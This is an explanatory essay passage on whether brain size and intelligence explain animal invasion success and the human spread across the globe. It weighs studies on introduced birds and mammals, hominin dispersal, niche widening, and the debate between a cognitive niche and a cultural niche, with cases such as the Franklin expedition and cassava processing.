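Brain size also had no significant effect on which introduced parrot species bred in the wild in the United States, according to Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023) in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*. People have seen 73 introduced parrot species in the wild there, and about a third have established breeding populations. The researchers nevertheless credit the parrots' success partly to intelligence. The finding and the explanation could both be true, since parrots as a group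 have large brains for birds, and intelligence could help them all without explaining why only some species bred. But evidence for that would have to come from comparing parrots with other birds, not from the parrot data alone. Dickinson and colleagues call their analysis cursory, partly because it leaves out how many birds founded each population and how long ago people first saw each species in the wild.

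Grouse are a problem for the hypothesis even in their native range. They survive some of the harshest and least predictable winters on Earth, yet their brains are among the smallest of any birds relative to body size. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, compared 1,280 non-migratory species to find out whether grouse were an exception. Relative brain size among these birds follows a bell curve in most of the world, but it has two peaks in the regions with the most variable temperatures, where many species have large brains, many have small ones and almost none fall in between.

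The small-brained species instead survive by having large bodies that hold heat and fat, eating twigs, buds and conifer needles that are available all winter, and laying enough eggs to recover from heavy losses. A grouse can eat needles through the winter, whereas a raven may survive by remembering where it hid food. Digesting needles takes a large gut. Large guts and large brains both use a lot of energy, so a bird can hardly support both.

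The result is similar in cities. *Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* compares 629 species in 27 cities and finds that larger brains generally help birds tolerate urban life, though small-brained species can also be very successful there.

### Clever individuals or varied populations

The cognitive buffer hypothesis assumes that a large brain lets each animal adjust its behaviour. Carrete and Tella (2011), in *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size*, found signs of a different mechanism, based on differences between individuals, in birds moving into a young South American city. They drove towards birds in the countryside and measured how close the car came before each one fled. Species were more likely to have moved into the city if they had larger brains or if their members varied widely in how soon they fled. When the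 researchers put both factors in one model, brain size no longer helped predict which species had moved in (p = 0.86).

Individual burrowing owls, one of the species in the study, are very consistent in how close they let people come. The owls in town may therefore be the ones that were never very frightened, rather than clever owls that learned to relax. If so, selection among different individuals can explain what the hypothesis attributes to learning. The key comparison covers only 21 species, but *Intraspecific trait variation is correlated with establishment success of alien mammals* (Gonzalez-Suarez, Bacher and Jeschke, 2015) provides similar evidence from mammals.

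More recent work on birds again points to innovation. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* criticises earlier studies for relying on brain size when innovation is a more direct measure of how well a species copes with change. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Big-brained alien birds tend to occur climatic niche shifts*, examined whether introduced birds had moved into climates unlike those of their native ranges. Relative brain size had no direct effect on these shifts, but it had an indirect effect through innovation, mainly through new feeding techniques rather than new foods. Because the data are observational, this kind of analysis shows only that the correlations are consistent with brain size acting through innovation.

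### Numbers, climate and litters

The number of animals released is a more reliable predictor than brain size, for reasons that have little to do with the animals' traits. If four animals arrive and each is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all four are the same sex is one in eight. For twenty animals, it is about one in half a million. A larger group is also more likely to survive a bad winter and less likely to suffer from inbreeding.

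Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed a worldwide dataset on introduced birds with better methods and found that founding numbers had a strong positive effect on establishment success. A recent analysis of the same data had reported no effect, which they attributed to its statistical methods.

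Climate is harder to compare with brain size because the large studies measure it badly. The mammal study only checked whether a species stayed within its native region, and a single region can contain both desert and rainforest, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence that climate doesn't matter. Capellini and colleagues, drawing on more local studies, report that when a generally successful species fails somewhere, the main reasons are unsuitable habitat and too few releases. But the new climate doesn't have to match the old one exactly, since more than three-quarters of the birds in Jin's study had expanded noticeably into climates they didn't occupy at home.

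The 2008 mammal study found that the number of offspring per year had no effect, but Capellini and colleagues, using a larger set of species, found that litter size did. Each extra offspring per litter raised the chance of establishment by 3.8 per cent in relative terms, and the chance of spreading widely afterwards by 4.9 per cent. Larger litters make a population grow faster, and so spread faster. Among Drake's fish, by contrast, species that laid more eggs did worse, probably because fish that lay huge numbers of eggs seldom look after them.

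The main studies of brain size measure whether a species establishes itself in a new place, but not how far it spreads afterwards. In these studies, a population confined to one valley counts as a success, just like the starlings that spread across North America. Capellini and colleagues studied both stages in mammals but didn't include brain size among their traits, so it remains unclear whether large-brained mammals occupy more land once they have settled.

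### From released animals to people

Flexible behaviour probably moderately improves a land vertebrate's odds of settling in a new place. The pattern in birds and mammals remains after reasonable controls, and the link with innovation makes a cognitive explanation plausible. But the number of animals released matters at least as much, and a species with a tough gut or enough young can succeed without a large brain.

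Even this moderate advantage may not apply when animals travel on their own. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compares 121 bird families and finds that those with larger brains were no more likely to have species living on oceanic islands. Small-brained birds such as pigeons and rails reached islands, as did large-brained birds such as crows and parrots. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but mostly because larger brains evolved after they arrived. The review *How to behave when marooned* reports that even among crows and ravens, brain size doesn't predict which species colonise islands.

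It is less clear whether birds that moved into seasonal climates on the mainland evolved large brains before or after the move. If large brains evolved afterwards, they can't have caused it. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found evidence consistent with species evolving larger brains when they entered these climates. A press release on work by Fristoe and Botero, carried by Birding Wire, reports that species that already had large brains were more likely to move there.

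None of these results gives a number that we can apply to humans. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, far beyond the range in the introduction studies, and a trend among deer and mice might level off or steepen at larger brain sizes. The studies also leave out the most obvious use of intelligence in human expansion, which is building boats to cross the sea. Released deer were carried by ship, and pigeons can fly to islands. After arriving, a deer relies mostly on what it learns for itself and from the few others released with it, while human settlers bring fire, clothes and fish-hooks that none of them had to invent.

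## How did humans come to live on almost all of the land?

Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) left Africa long before *Homo sapiens* existed. At Dmanisi in Georgia, archaeologists found skulls about 1.8 million years old that held brains of roughly 550 to 730 cubic centimetres, about half the size of ours. Hominins may have reached China even earlier, if stone tools found there really are 2.1 million years old. *Homo erectus* later lived as far away as Java. Hominins with small brains and simple tools could therefore already spread across much of a continent.

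Some hominins crossed the sea. Deep water separated the Indonesian island of Flores from mainland Asia even when sea levels were lowest, yet hominins left stone tools there about a million years ago. A later species on the island, *Homo floresiensis*, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, similar to a chimpanzee's, perhaps because its ancestors shrank after they arrived. Nobody knows how the first hominins reached Flores. They may have built rafts, but a flood or tsunami could also have swept a few of them out to sea on a mat of vegetation, much as the lizard reached its island.

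As far as anyone knows, these earlier hominins never settled Australia, the high Arctic or the Americas. *Homo sapiens* settled all three, but only after living in Africa for a very long time.

### Early exits and a lasting one

*Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago. There are signs of the species in Europe from about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia from about 177,000 years ago and in China from between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago (Saltré, Chadœuf and colleagues, 2024, *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans*). These early emigrants left little or no trace in the DNA of living people. Everyone outside Africa today gets most of their ancestry from a small population that began to spread about 50,000 years ago (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025, *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa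 dispersal*). The earlier groups may have died out, or the later arrivals may have absorbed so few of them that geneticists cannot detect their contribution.

The table gives rough dates for the lasting settlement of other regions. New finds could push any of them back.

| Region | *Homo sapiens* there by about | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea, then one landmass | 50,000 years ago | Open sea |
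| Southern Europe | 46,000 years ago | Cold winters, and Neanderthals already living there |
| Arctic Siberia | 32,000 years ago | Extreme cold |
| North America | 16,000 years ago | Ice sheets |
| Southern South America | 14,600 years ago | Distance |
| Greenland | 4,500 years ago | Extreme cold and sea ice |

The date when people first reached Australia is disputed. Some archaeologists date stone tools from a northern rock shelter to about 65,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the genetic date for the spread out of Africa. Whenever they arrived, people had to cross tens of kilometres of open water. Population modellers estimate that a lasting settlement probably needed more than a thousand founders, and a group that large is unlikely to have drifted there by accident.

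The American dates are also in dispute, because footprints in New Mexico appear to be 21,000 to 23,000 years old. Saltré and colleagues think a few small groups could have arrived that early. If everyone arrived later, people covered at least 11,000 kilometres from the Pacific Northwest to southern South America in about 1,400 years. That is nearly eight kilometres a year, compared with about one for early farmers spreading across Europe. This speed suggests that people either moved down the coast in long jumps or started earlier.

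People reached the remote Pacific islands only within the last few thousand years, and Antarctica still has no permanent population.

### A wider niche in Africa

People who left Africa about 50,000 years ago succeeded where earlier groups had failed. To find out why, Hallett and colleagues looked for a change that took place before that departure. They assembled 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa, all between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and used climate simulations to estimate the conditions at each place when people lived there. The five conditions were leaf cover, the yearly range of temperature, the temperatures of the wettest and warmest quarters of the year, and rainfall in the wettest quarter.

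They then compared two statistical models of where people lived. Both models estimate which conditions made human presence more likely by comparing each occupied site with 200 random locations from the same period. In the fixed-niche model, people have the same tolerances throughout, so the area they can live in changes only when the climate does. In the changing-niche model, the tolerances can change too. Recent sites survive better than old ones, so the researchers sampled a similar number of sites from each period. They ran the analysis 100 times with different random samples. The changing-niche model was clearly better in 91 of the 100 runs, and in 95 when they used a second climate simulation.

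According to the changing-niche model, people began to use a wider range of habitats about 70,000 years ago. They moved further into the forests of West and Central Africa and stayed in deserts during dry periods, when they would previously have left. This widening peaked about 50,000 years ago, and another began about 29,000 years ago. The fixed-niche model shows neither widening, so changes in climate alone don't explain them.

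The evidence for the earlier part of the period is thin. Before 78,000 years ago, each time slice has at most about eight layers, and only two layers in the entire database come from tropical rainforest. In 2025, too late for Hallett's database, other archaeologists reported that people had lived in wet forest in what is now Ivory Coast about 150,000 years ago. People in at least some places evidently knew how to live in forests long before 70,000 years ago, so the change may have been in how many people did so.

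Still, a wider niche would help explain the timing of the exit, because people who could live in deserts would not have had to wait for them to turn green. Andrea Manica, one of the senior researchers, points out in *Before Dispersing out of Africa, Humans Learned to Thrive in Diverse Habitats* (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, 2025) that earlier groups seem to have left when heavy rain turned the deserts of the Sahara and Arabia green. Between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, even the easiest route out of Africa was harder than it had been for those groups, yet the people who left then settled permanently.

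Manica told The New York Times (2025) that the cause of the wider niche "probably was not just one magical adaptation". He speculated that people learned different skills in different places and that, as they moved into harsher country, they removed the barriers between populations. More contact would have spread more ideas, which would have let people move into still more places. This is plausible, but the models don't test it, because the database records where people lived and the climate there, not whom they met. The journal article treats contact mainly as a likely result of the wider niche and leaves open what caused the change.

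### Warm, wet and not too wooded

The landscape also influenced where people went. Saltré and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to map when humans arrived across northern Eurasia and the Americas, and 27,506 DNA sequences from living Indigenous people to map genetic distances. They then used an algorithm to search both maps for the most likely routes between distant places, and compared these with alternative routes.

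The more likely routes were generally warmer and wetter than the others, and less forested (about 37 per cent forest, compared with 46 per cent). Many ran along the border between forest and grassland, and some followed great rivers such as the Danube and the Lena. Being close to the coast made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that environmental conditions constrained the main routes, although they accept that culture may have mattered more at a local scale. Their method leaves out Australia and most of southern Asia because radiocarbon dating works only for about the last 50,000 years.

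This can fit with Hallett's results. A wider niche lets people live in more places, but they will still tend to settle first where food and water are easiest to find, as wolves do. But the Lena valley was already there when earlier hominins lived in Asia, so a good route can't explain why it was *Homo sapiens* that followed it into the Arctic.

### Eighty-eight million years of evolution

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2026) tried to calculate how unusual the human range is. He combined range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals into maps for larger groups of relatives (genera, families and orders). He then modelled how the area a group occupies depends on its age, its number of species and the variation in their body mass, which are all rough indicators of how much the group has evolved.

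Perreault used these relationships to calculate how long a typical group of mammals would take to occupy as much land as humans do. Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* gives that area as about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres), nearly all the land outside Antarctica. The typical group would take about 88 million years and, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, would split into some 2,200 species. Humans did it as a single species in about 300,000 years.

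Perreault attributes the difference to culture. People who moved north could copy warmer clothing from one another instead of waiting for thicker fur to evolve. He also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups, which are much smaller. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* (Hamilton, Walker and Kempes, 2020) found that a mammal species' range is on average about 250 times as large as a language group's. So humans as a whole are generalists, but each group specialises in its own surroundings. Inuit hunters, for example, might not survive long in the Kalahari. Perreault adds that human groups can specialise like this without the geographic isolation that new species usually need (quoted in *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread*, World Socialist Web Site, 2026).

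(The university also gives 64 square miles as the range of a typical wild mammal, which must be a slip. By Hamilton's ratio, the average language would then cover less than a square kilometre.)

The figure of 88 million years is an average, and some mammals have spread much faster. Grey wolves, the next most widespread single species, cover half as much land as humans and are probably no more than about a million years old. A species' age is also a weak predictor of its range. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examines 26,345 lineages and finds that older species have larger ranges, but the standardised effect is only 0.16. Perreault worked with groups of species, where the relationship may be stronger. But *Evolutionary and ecological success is decoupled in mammals* (Faurby and Antonelli, 2018) finds that groups with larger bodies and wider climatic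 niches have larger total ranges, so a group's range partly reflects how easily its members colonise new places.

The comparison also depends on the starting date. Measured from the first hominins outside Africa about two million years ago, humans spread about 44 times faster than the typical mammal group, rather than 300 times. Measured from the lasting dispersal 50,000 years ago, they spread more than 1,700 times faster. Humans spread much faster in every version, but the exact multiple doesn't mean much.

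A more serious problem is that Perreault's calculation can't identify culture as the cause. It shows how far humans depart from the mammalian pattern, but humans differ from other mammals in many ways at once, as in the comparison with chimpanzees. The cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the explanation could be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination of them.

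### How fast tools change

More direct evidence that culture changes faster than bodies comes from an earlier comparison. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the size of artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and longhouses, and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He measured both in darwins:

rate = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

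Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Perreault compared the rates over equal intervals because a simple average would be misleading. Changes in opposite directions cancel out over long periods, which makes evolution look slower, and researchers have measured many animals over far longer periods than any arrowhead.

| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts |
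|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5 per cent change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2 per cent) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6 per cent) | 349 darwins (42 per cent) |

Over a year, artefacts and biological traits change at close to the same rate, but over a thousand years artefacts change almost six times as fast. Perreault also found that culture changed faster per generation, which matters because people reproduce slowly. A mouse population can go through dozens of generations in the time a human population goes through one, but people can change their tools several times within a lifetime.

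A sixfold difference is much smaller than the 300-fold one in the later study, although the two don't measure the same thing. Fashion or careless copying can make pots thicker without helping anyone live anywhere new, and a single invention such as the eyed needle could let people live in a new climate zone while hardly changing the average size of artefacts. The earlier study supports the assumption that culture can change quickly enough to explain the human expansion, but it doesn't show which changes let people live in new places.

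### Large brains and a long wait

The timing of the human expansion fits poorly with the idea that larger brains caused it. *Homo sapiens* living at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 300,000 years ago had brains within the size range of people today, but the lasting spread beyond Africa began about 250,000 years later. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, averaging perhaps 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres compared with about 1,350 in living people, yet they never spread beyond Europe and western and central Asia. However, they were more heavily built, so their brains were not larger relative to body weight.

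A brain can change without growing. The anthropologists Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the rounded shape of the modern human brain evolved gradually and reached its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This period overlaps with the widening of the niche, so an internal reorganisation might have made people better at planning or learning. But skulls show only the outer shape of the brain, and nobody knows whether or how the rounder shape affected thought.

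A more dramatic proposal is that a chance mutation made people more creative about 50,000 years ago. A major difficulty, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, is that Neanderthal culture seems to have accelerated at about the same time, even though Neanderthals were a separate population. The African record doesn't fit a sudden change either. Hallett and colleagues note that complex weapons and symbolic behaviour appeared there well before 70,000 years ago, with long periods of little change between short bursts of innovation in different regions. Some African populations also began to separate from others more than 200,000 years ago, yet all human populations have language and can learn one another's skills. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to all of them.

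*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* suggests climate as an alternative trigger. The second half of the last ice age had the fastest climate swings on record, which could have favoured animals that adjust through culture over competitors that can't. Larger human populations would then have produced more innovations.

People had large brains for a quarter of a million years before they spread worldwide, so a large brain was not enough by itself to cause the expansion. It may still have been necessary. But anyone who argues that it was the main cause has to explain what else was missing for so long.

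### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when *Homo sapiens* arrived to stay. Within several thousand years, about 40,000 years ago, the Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, though most people outside Africa still have about 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Both populations had large brains, so the Neanderthals' disappearance is probably the closest thing to a historical test of whether *Homo sapiens* outlasted them by being cleverer.

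Some researchers think a cognitive advantage over Neanderthals helped modern humans spread. In laboratory experiments, the modern human version of a gene called *TKTL1* produced more of the cells that build the outer layer of the brain than the Neanderthal version did. Critics replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Neanderthals made birch-tar glue and probably wore eagle talons as jewellery. Both groups used the Levallois technique, in which a toolmaker first shapes a stone core so that a flake of the right form comes off it. *Hypothesis*, a paper on Neanderthal origins, proposes that the two groups shared such methods because, some 400,000 to 250,000 years ago, modern humans had spread into Eurasia and mixed with the local population. A cognitive difference is still possible, but it is hard to infer from the artefacts because people with the same brains can make very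 different tools.

Culture could also have decided the outcome between two equally intelligent populations. Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, use a model with feedback between population and culture. A larger population can maintain more skills, and more skills let the land support a larger population. For modern humans, the model amounts to the equation for Fisher's wave with a competitor and a variable limit:

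∂N/∂t = rN(1 − (N + bA)/M) + D∇²N

N is the density of modern humans, A is the density of the archaic humans already there, and b is the strength of competition between them. As before, r is the growth rate and D measures movement. ∇² is the two-dimensional version of the second derivative in Fisher's equation. M is the density the land can support, which jumps from a low value to a high one once there are enough skilled people. The archaic humans follow the same equation with N and A swapped, and they reproduce, move and learn exactly as the modern humans do.

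In the main example, the density the land supports, M, is 20 at a low level of culture and 50 at a high one, and a population must reach a density of 26 to move from the low level to the high one. A low-culture population levels off at 20 and never reaches that density, whereas a population that starts at 50 stays at 50. Modern humans spread from a high-culture homeland in two waves. In the first, small numbers of them move in among the archaic humans, and both groups settle at a density of about 13. The second wave brings the dense, high-culture population. Because b is 0.5, 50 modern humans take as much from the archaic humans as 25 additional archaic humans would. The land supports only 20 archaic humans at their level of culture, so they die out.

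The model shows that one population can replace another without having better brains. But it starts with modern humans in the high-culture state, and if archaic humans started there instead, the same equations would have them replace modern humans. The model doesn't explain why modern humans reached that state first, and a cognitive advantage is one possible explanation.

Kumata and colleagues also modelled the two waves passing through a narrow corridor, such as the Sinai Peninsula. The first wave always got through. The second slowed down at the far end, and if the corridor was narrow enough it stopped there, because people leaving the corridor spread out in all directions and their density fell below the level needed to sustain the culture. With the growth rate and mobility used earlier to illustrate Fisher's equation, the second wave would stop if the corridor were narrower than about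 50 kilometres. In this model, people can occupy new land without an advanced culture but need one to become numerous there. That might be why *Homo sapiens* could live alongside Neanderthals in some places for a long time before replacing them.

Modern humans may even have replaced Neanderthals without either group having an advantage. In 2017 the biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman published a model in which Neanderthal and modern human bands were equally likely to survive and multiply, and a band that died out left room for another. If a region has 100 bands and ten of them are modern, chance alone will eventually leave only modern bands in 10 per cent of cases. But if modern bands keep arriving from Africa and no Neanderthal bands arrive, only modern bands will eventually remain, because migration can bring modern humans back after they die out in the region but cannot bring back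 Neanderthals.

Kolodny and Feldman offered this model as a baseline, so that anyone who claims that modern humans had an advantage has to show that the evidence requires it. The model needs a steady flow of migrants in one direction. It also has to account for Neanderthals surviving for 170,000 years after *Homo sapiens* began entering their territory about 210,000 years ago. If chance and migration were enough to replace Neanderthals within a few thousand years, many more migrants must have been coming by then than before. The wider niche that Hallett and colleagues found in Africa could have supplied these migrants, since people who could live in dry country could keep arriving even when the desert was not green.

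## Did people spread by working things out or by inheriting know-how?

The people who began staying in African deserts through dry periods about 70,000 years ago had to know where to find water and which plants were safe to eat. A few people in each generation may have been clever enough to work this out, or almost everyone may have copied their elders' methods, which had slowly improved. Perreault's comparison with other mammals can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a warm coat lets people move north whether they invented it or copied it.

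Researchers who stress reasoning say that humans live in a "cognitive niche", while those who stress inherited know-how call it a "cultural niche". Both groups use "niche" loosely to mean a way of making a living that can work in many habitats.

### Smoking out an armadillo

The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore (1987) introduced the idea of the cognitive niche in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*. They start by noting that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off not being eaten. Plants have therefore evolved poisons, and prey have evolved speed, shells and burrows. These defences are genetic, so they stay fixed during an animal's lifetime. Most predators' methods of attack evolve just as slowly.

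Humans can attack prey in ways it never met during its evolution. They form a mental model of what causes what, use it to predict which actions will work, and then carry them out. For example, a burrow protects an animal from most predators, but not from a person who thinks of using smoke. Tooby and DeVore argue that this ability gave people thousands of new foods, including buried roots, bone marrow and plants that are poisonous until cooked. They also credit this kind of reasoning with the human spread into every habitat on land, because it works anywhere.

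Tooby and DeVore thought language evolved along with reasoning about cause and effect, or soon after it, because language lets people exchange their causal models, so that one discovery can benefit the discoverer's relatives for generations. The cognitive niche therefore includes inherited knowledge, but people mostly inherit an understanding of how things work.

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Pinker (2010) uses the idea to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought natural selection couldn't explain why hunter-gatherers had a brain nearly as good as a philosopher's, since they needed one only slightly better than an ape's. Pinker replies that foraging takes a great deal of reasoning, and gives an example that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomamö of the Amazon.

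Yanomamö hunters look for a cloud of insects that gathers only at the entrances of occupied armadillo burrows. They light crusts from old termite nests, which burn slowly and give off thick smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere shows them the other exits, which they block. Then they listen at the ground for the animal and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot to learn where the burrow ran. He laid the same length of vine along the ground above the burrow to show where to dig, and they found the armadillo.

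Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this method and improvised the rest. Chagnon's account doesn't show exactly which parts were inherited, but the vine looks like improvisation, while the termite nests and the insects look like things a boy would learn from older relatives. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond what people ordinarily call history.

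### Nobody is clever enough

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people can live where they do because they copy tools and practices that have improved over many generations, often without knowing why these work. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that these abilities are enough to explain where people live. In their view, nobody is clever enough to work out how to survive in even one of the habitats that hunter-gatherers occupy.

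They also point out that intelligence varies a lot among other mammals, but even the cleverest have nothing like the geographic range of humans. Chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums. Yet the Virginia opossum lives from Costa Rica to southern Canada, while wild chimpanzees live only in tropical Africa.

The two accounts overlap considerably, since both include reasoning and learning from others. But if the cognitive niche is the better explanation, people who use a tool should generally understand it, because somebody worked it out and passed on the explanation. If the cultural niche is the better explanation, many practices should work for reasons their users can't explain, and clever people who lack those practices should do badly.

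### Why cheap copying isn't enough

Copying saves effort, because one person makes a discovery and everyone else can learn it with little work. Supporters of the cognitive niche can explain copying this way, but Boyd and colleagues argue that saving effort can't be the whole explanation, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose a practice that suits local conditions is worth b, and working it out for yourself costs c. A person who does so gets b − c. An imitator pays nothing, but may copy a practice that is out of date or that comes from somewhere else. If p is the chance that the copied practice is suitable, the imitator gets pb on average. While imitators are rare, nearly everyone they copy has worked things out recently, so p is close to one and imitators do better. They become more common, start copying one another, and p falls. They stop spreading when

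pb = b − c

If b is 10 and c is 4, this happens when p reaches 0.6. Everyone then gets 6, the same as if nobody had copied anyone. The spread of imitation has not made the population any better at living in new places.

Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can work things out when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can also start from an inherited design and improve it slightly, which is easier than starting from nothing. If a bow is already fairly good, about half of all very small random changes will improve it, while most large ones will ruin it. Finally, they can copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't know what makes that person successful. The model is a good argument against the view that copying helps only because it saves effort, but defenders of the cognitive niche can fairly claim that their theory also includes working things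 out when the evidence is clear.

### Stranded on King William Island

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his expedition had three years' food and a large library. In 1846 ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the crews tried to escape on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and possibly also of lead poisoning from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

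The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, beginning in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues treat the comparison with Franklin's expedition as a kind of experiment. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to work out how to survive there, but they lacked the local knowledge that Amundsen sought out.

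As an experiment, it has weaknesses. Franklin's party numbered 129 and Amundsen's seven. Boyd and colleagues describe the central Arctic as unproductive even by Arctic standards and its people as living in small groups, so even expert hunters might have struggled to feed 129 men in one place. Franklin's men were also ill, and they had little reason to learn to hunt seals until their stores ran low. Writers also tend to retell the disasters, and nobody has listed all the stranded parties to see how many coped.

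Some newcomers did cope without local help. In 1743 four Russian walrus hunters went ashore on an uninhabited island in Svalbard, and ice carried off their ship. Three of them were still alive when another ship found them six years later. They had made spears from driftwood and scraps of iron, strung a bow with bear sinew and sewn clothes from skins. Their improvisation was impressive, but they came from a community of Arctic hunters on the White Sea, so they had brought a good deal of inherited knowledge with them.

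The explorers may have needed more time rather than better teachers, but that is harder to argue for the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who already lived in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few char although the streams were full of them. They remembered the missing tools but didn't know how to make them.

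About 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed the Polar Inuit how to make the tools they had gone without for about forty years. The Polar Inuit took up the tools at once, and their numbers, which had been falling, began to rise, so the tools were still useful. Unlike Franklin's men, the Polar Inuit were fit, knew the country and had a strong reason to work the problem out. But there were very few of them, and a larger population might have included someone who could.

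### How to stay warm

Boyd and colleagues describe what the Central Inuit (the Netsilik and their neighbours) had to know to live on King William Island, where winter months average between −25 and −35°C. The table breaks down some of the knowledge behind their clothes and houses. Nobody has tested how long this knowledge takes to rediscover, so the middle column is an informed guess.

| Piece of knowledge | Could one person discover it? | Why |
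|---|---|---|
| Caribou skin is warmer than seal or bear skin | Yes | Anyone who wears both will notice |
| Caribou killed in autumn have fur of the right thickness | Probably | It takes several years, with one autumn in each |
| Scraping, wetting and stretching a hide again and again makes it supple | In part | The hide improves visibly, but getting it right uses up many hides |
| A bell-shaped parka in several pieces holds heat, and lets moisture out when the hood is back | Unlikely | Cut, fit and layers affect one another, and each attempt costs skins and weeks of work |
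| A double stitch keeps boots watertight if the needle makes a hole narrower than the thread | Unlikely | Needle, thread and stitch all have to be right together |
| Blocks of hard snow can make a shelter | Probably | A rough shelter already helps |
| A long entrance tunnel below floor level keeps the warmth in | Unlikely | The Polar Inuit were building snow houses without one when explorers visited |
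| A stone lamp with a moss wick burns seal fat without soot | In part | Burning fat is easy, but a clean flame needs the right bowl, wick and tending |

A larger difficulty is that a newcomer needs most of this knowledge before the first winter. Suppose survival depends on twenty pieces of knowledge, and a very capable person has an 80 per cent chance of discovering each one in time. If the chances are independent, the probability of discovering all twenty is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because people can survive for a while without some of the knowledge, such as how to make good boots. Intelligence could still matter a lot, since someone with a 95 per cent chance of each discovery would have about a 36 per cent chance of making all twenty.

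The pieces also depend on one another. The thread comes from sinew along a caribou's spine, so the tailor needs a hunter who can kill caribou, usually from a distance. That takes a powerful bow, but the Central Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. They made short, curved ones and lashed woven sinew to the back instead of gluing it, probably because no glue they had would hold in the damp cold. So hunters needed caribou sinew to make good bows for hunting caribou. Fuel for the lamp comes from seals, which hunters ambush at breathing holes with a harpoon whose head detaches but stays tied to a line.

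But the first people to reach the Arctic didn't have to solve all of this at once. Their ancestors had moved north over many generations, through country that was already cold. Each generation could start with its parents' clothes and shelters and improve them a little. Clever people in each generation may have helped, but only because the earlier improvements had survived.

### Poison that nobody can taste

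Bitter manioc, a root crop from South America, contains compounds that release cyanide. Leaching and toasting make the root edible. But amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm if someone eats them for years, so people can't tell by taste whether a shortcut is safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, which defends the view that people depend on inherited know-how (the "cultural niche"), uses manioc processing as an example of a practice that has to survive people's attempts to improve on it.

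In parts of the Amazon, women traditionally take several days to prepare cassava. They scrape and grate the roots, rinse the pulp, leave it to stand and then bake it. A cook who dropped one of these steps to save time could reasonably conclude that it was useless, because the food would taste the same and nobody would fall ill that week. But in parts of Africa, where cassava arrived only a few centuries ago, people who shorten the processing during droughts and wars sometimes develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs.

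Both sides cite the detoxification of plants as evidence. Pinker lists it among the achievements of human reasoning. Reasoning may well explain how people learned to remove the bitterness from manioc, but it doesn't easily explain why they kept processing it after the bitterness had gone. The cultural explanation is that families who processed their manioc for longer stayed healthier, and others copied them. This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, because nobody recorded how the method developed.

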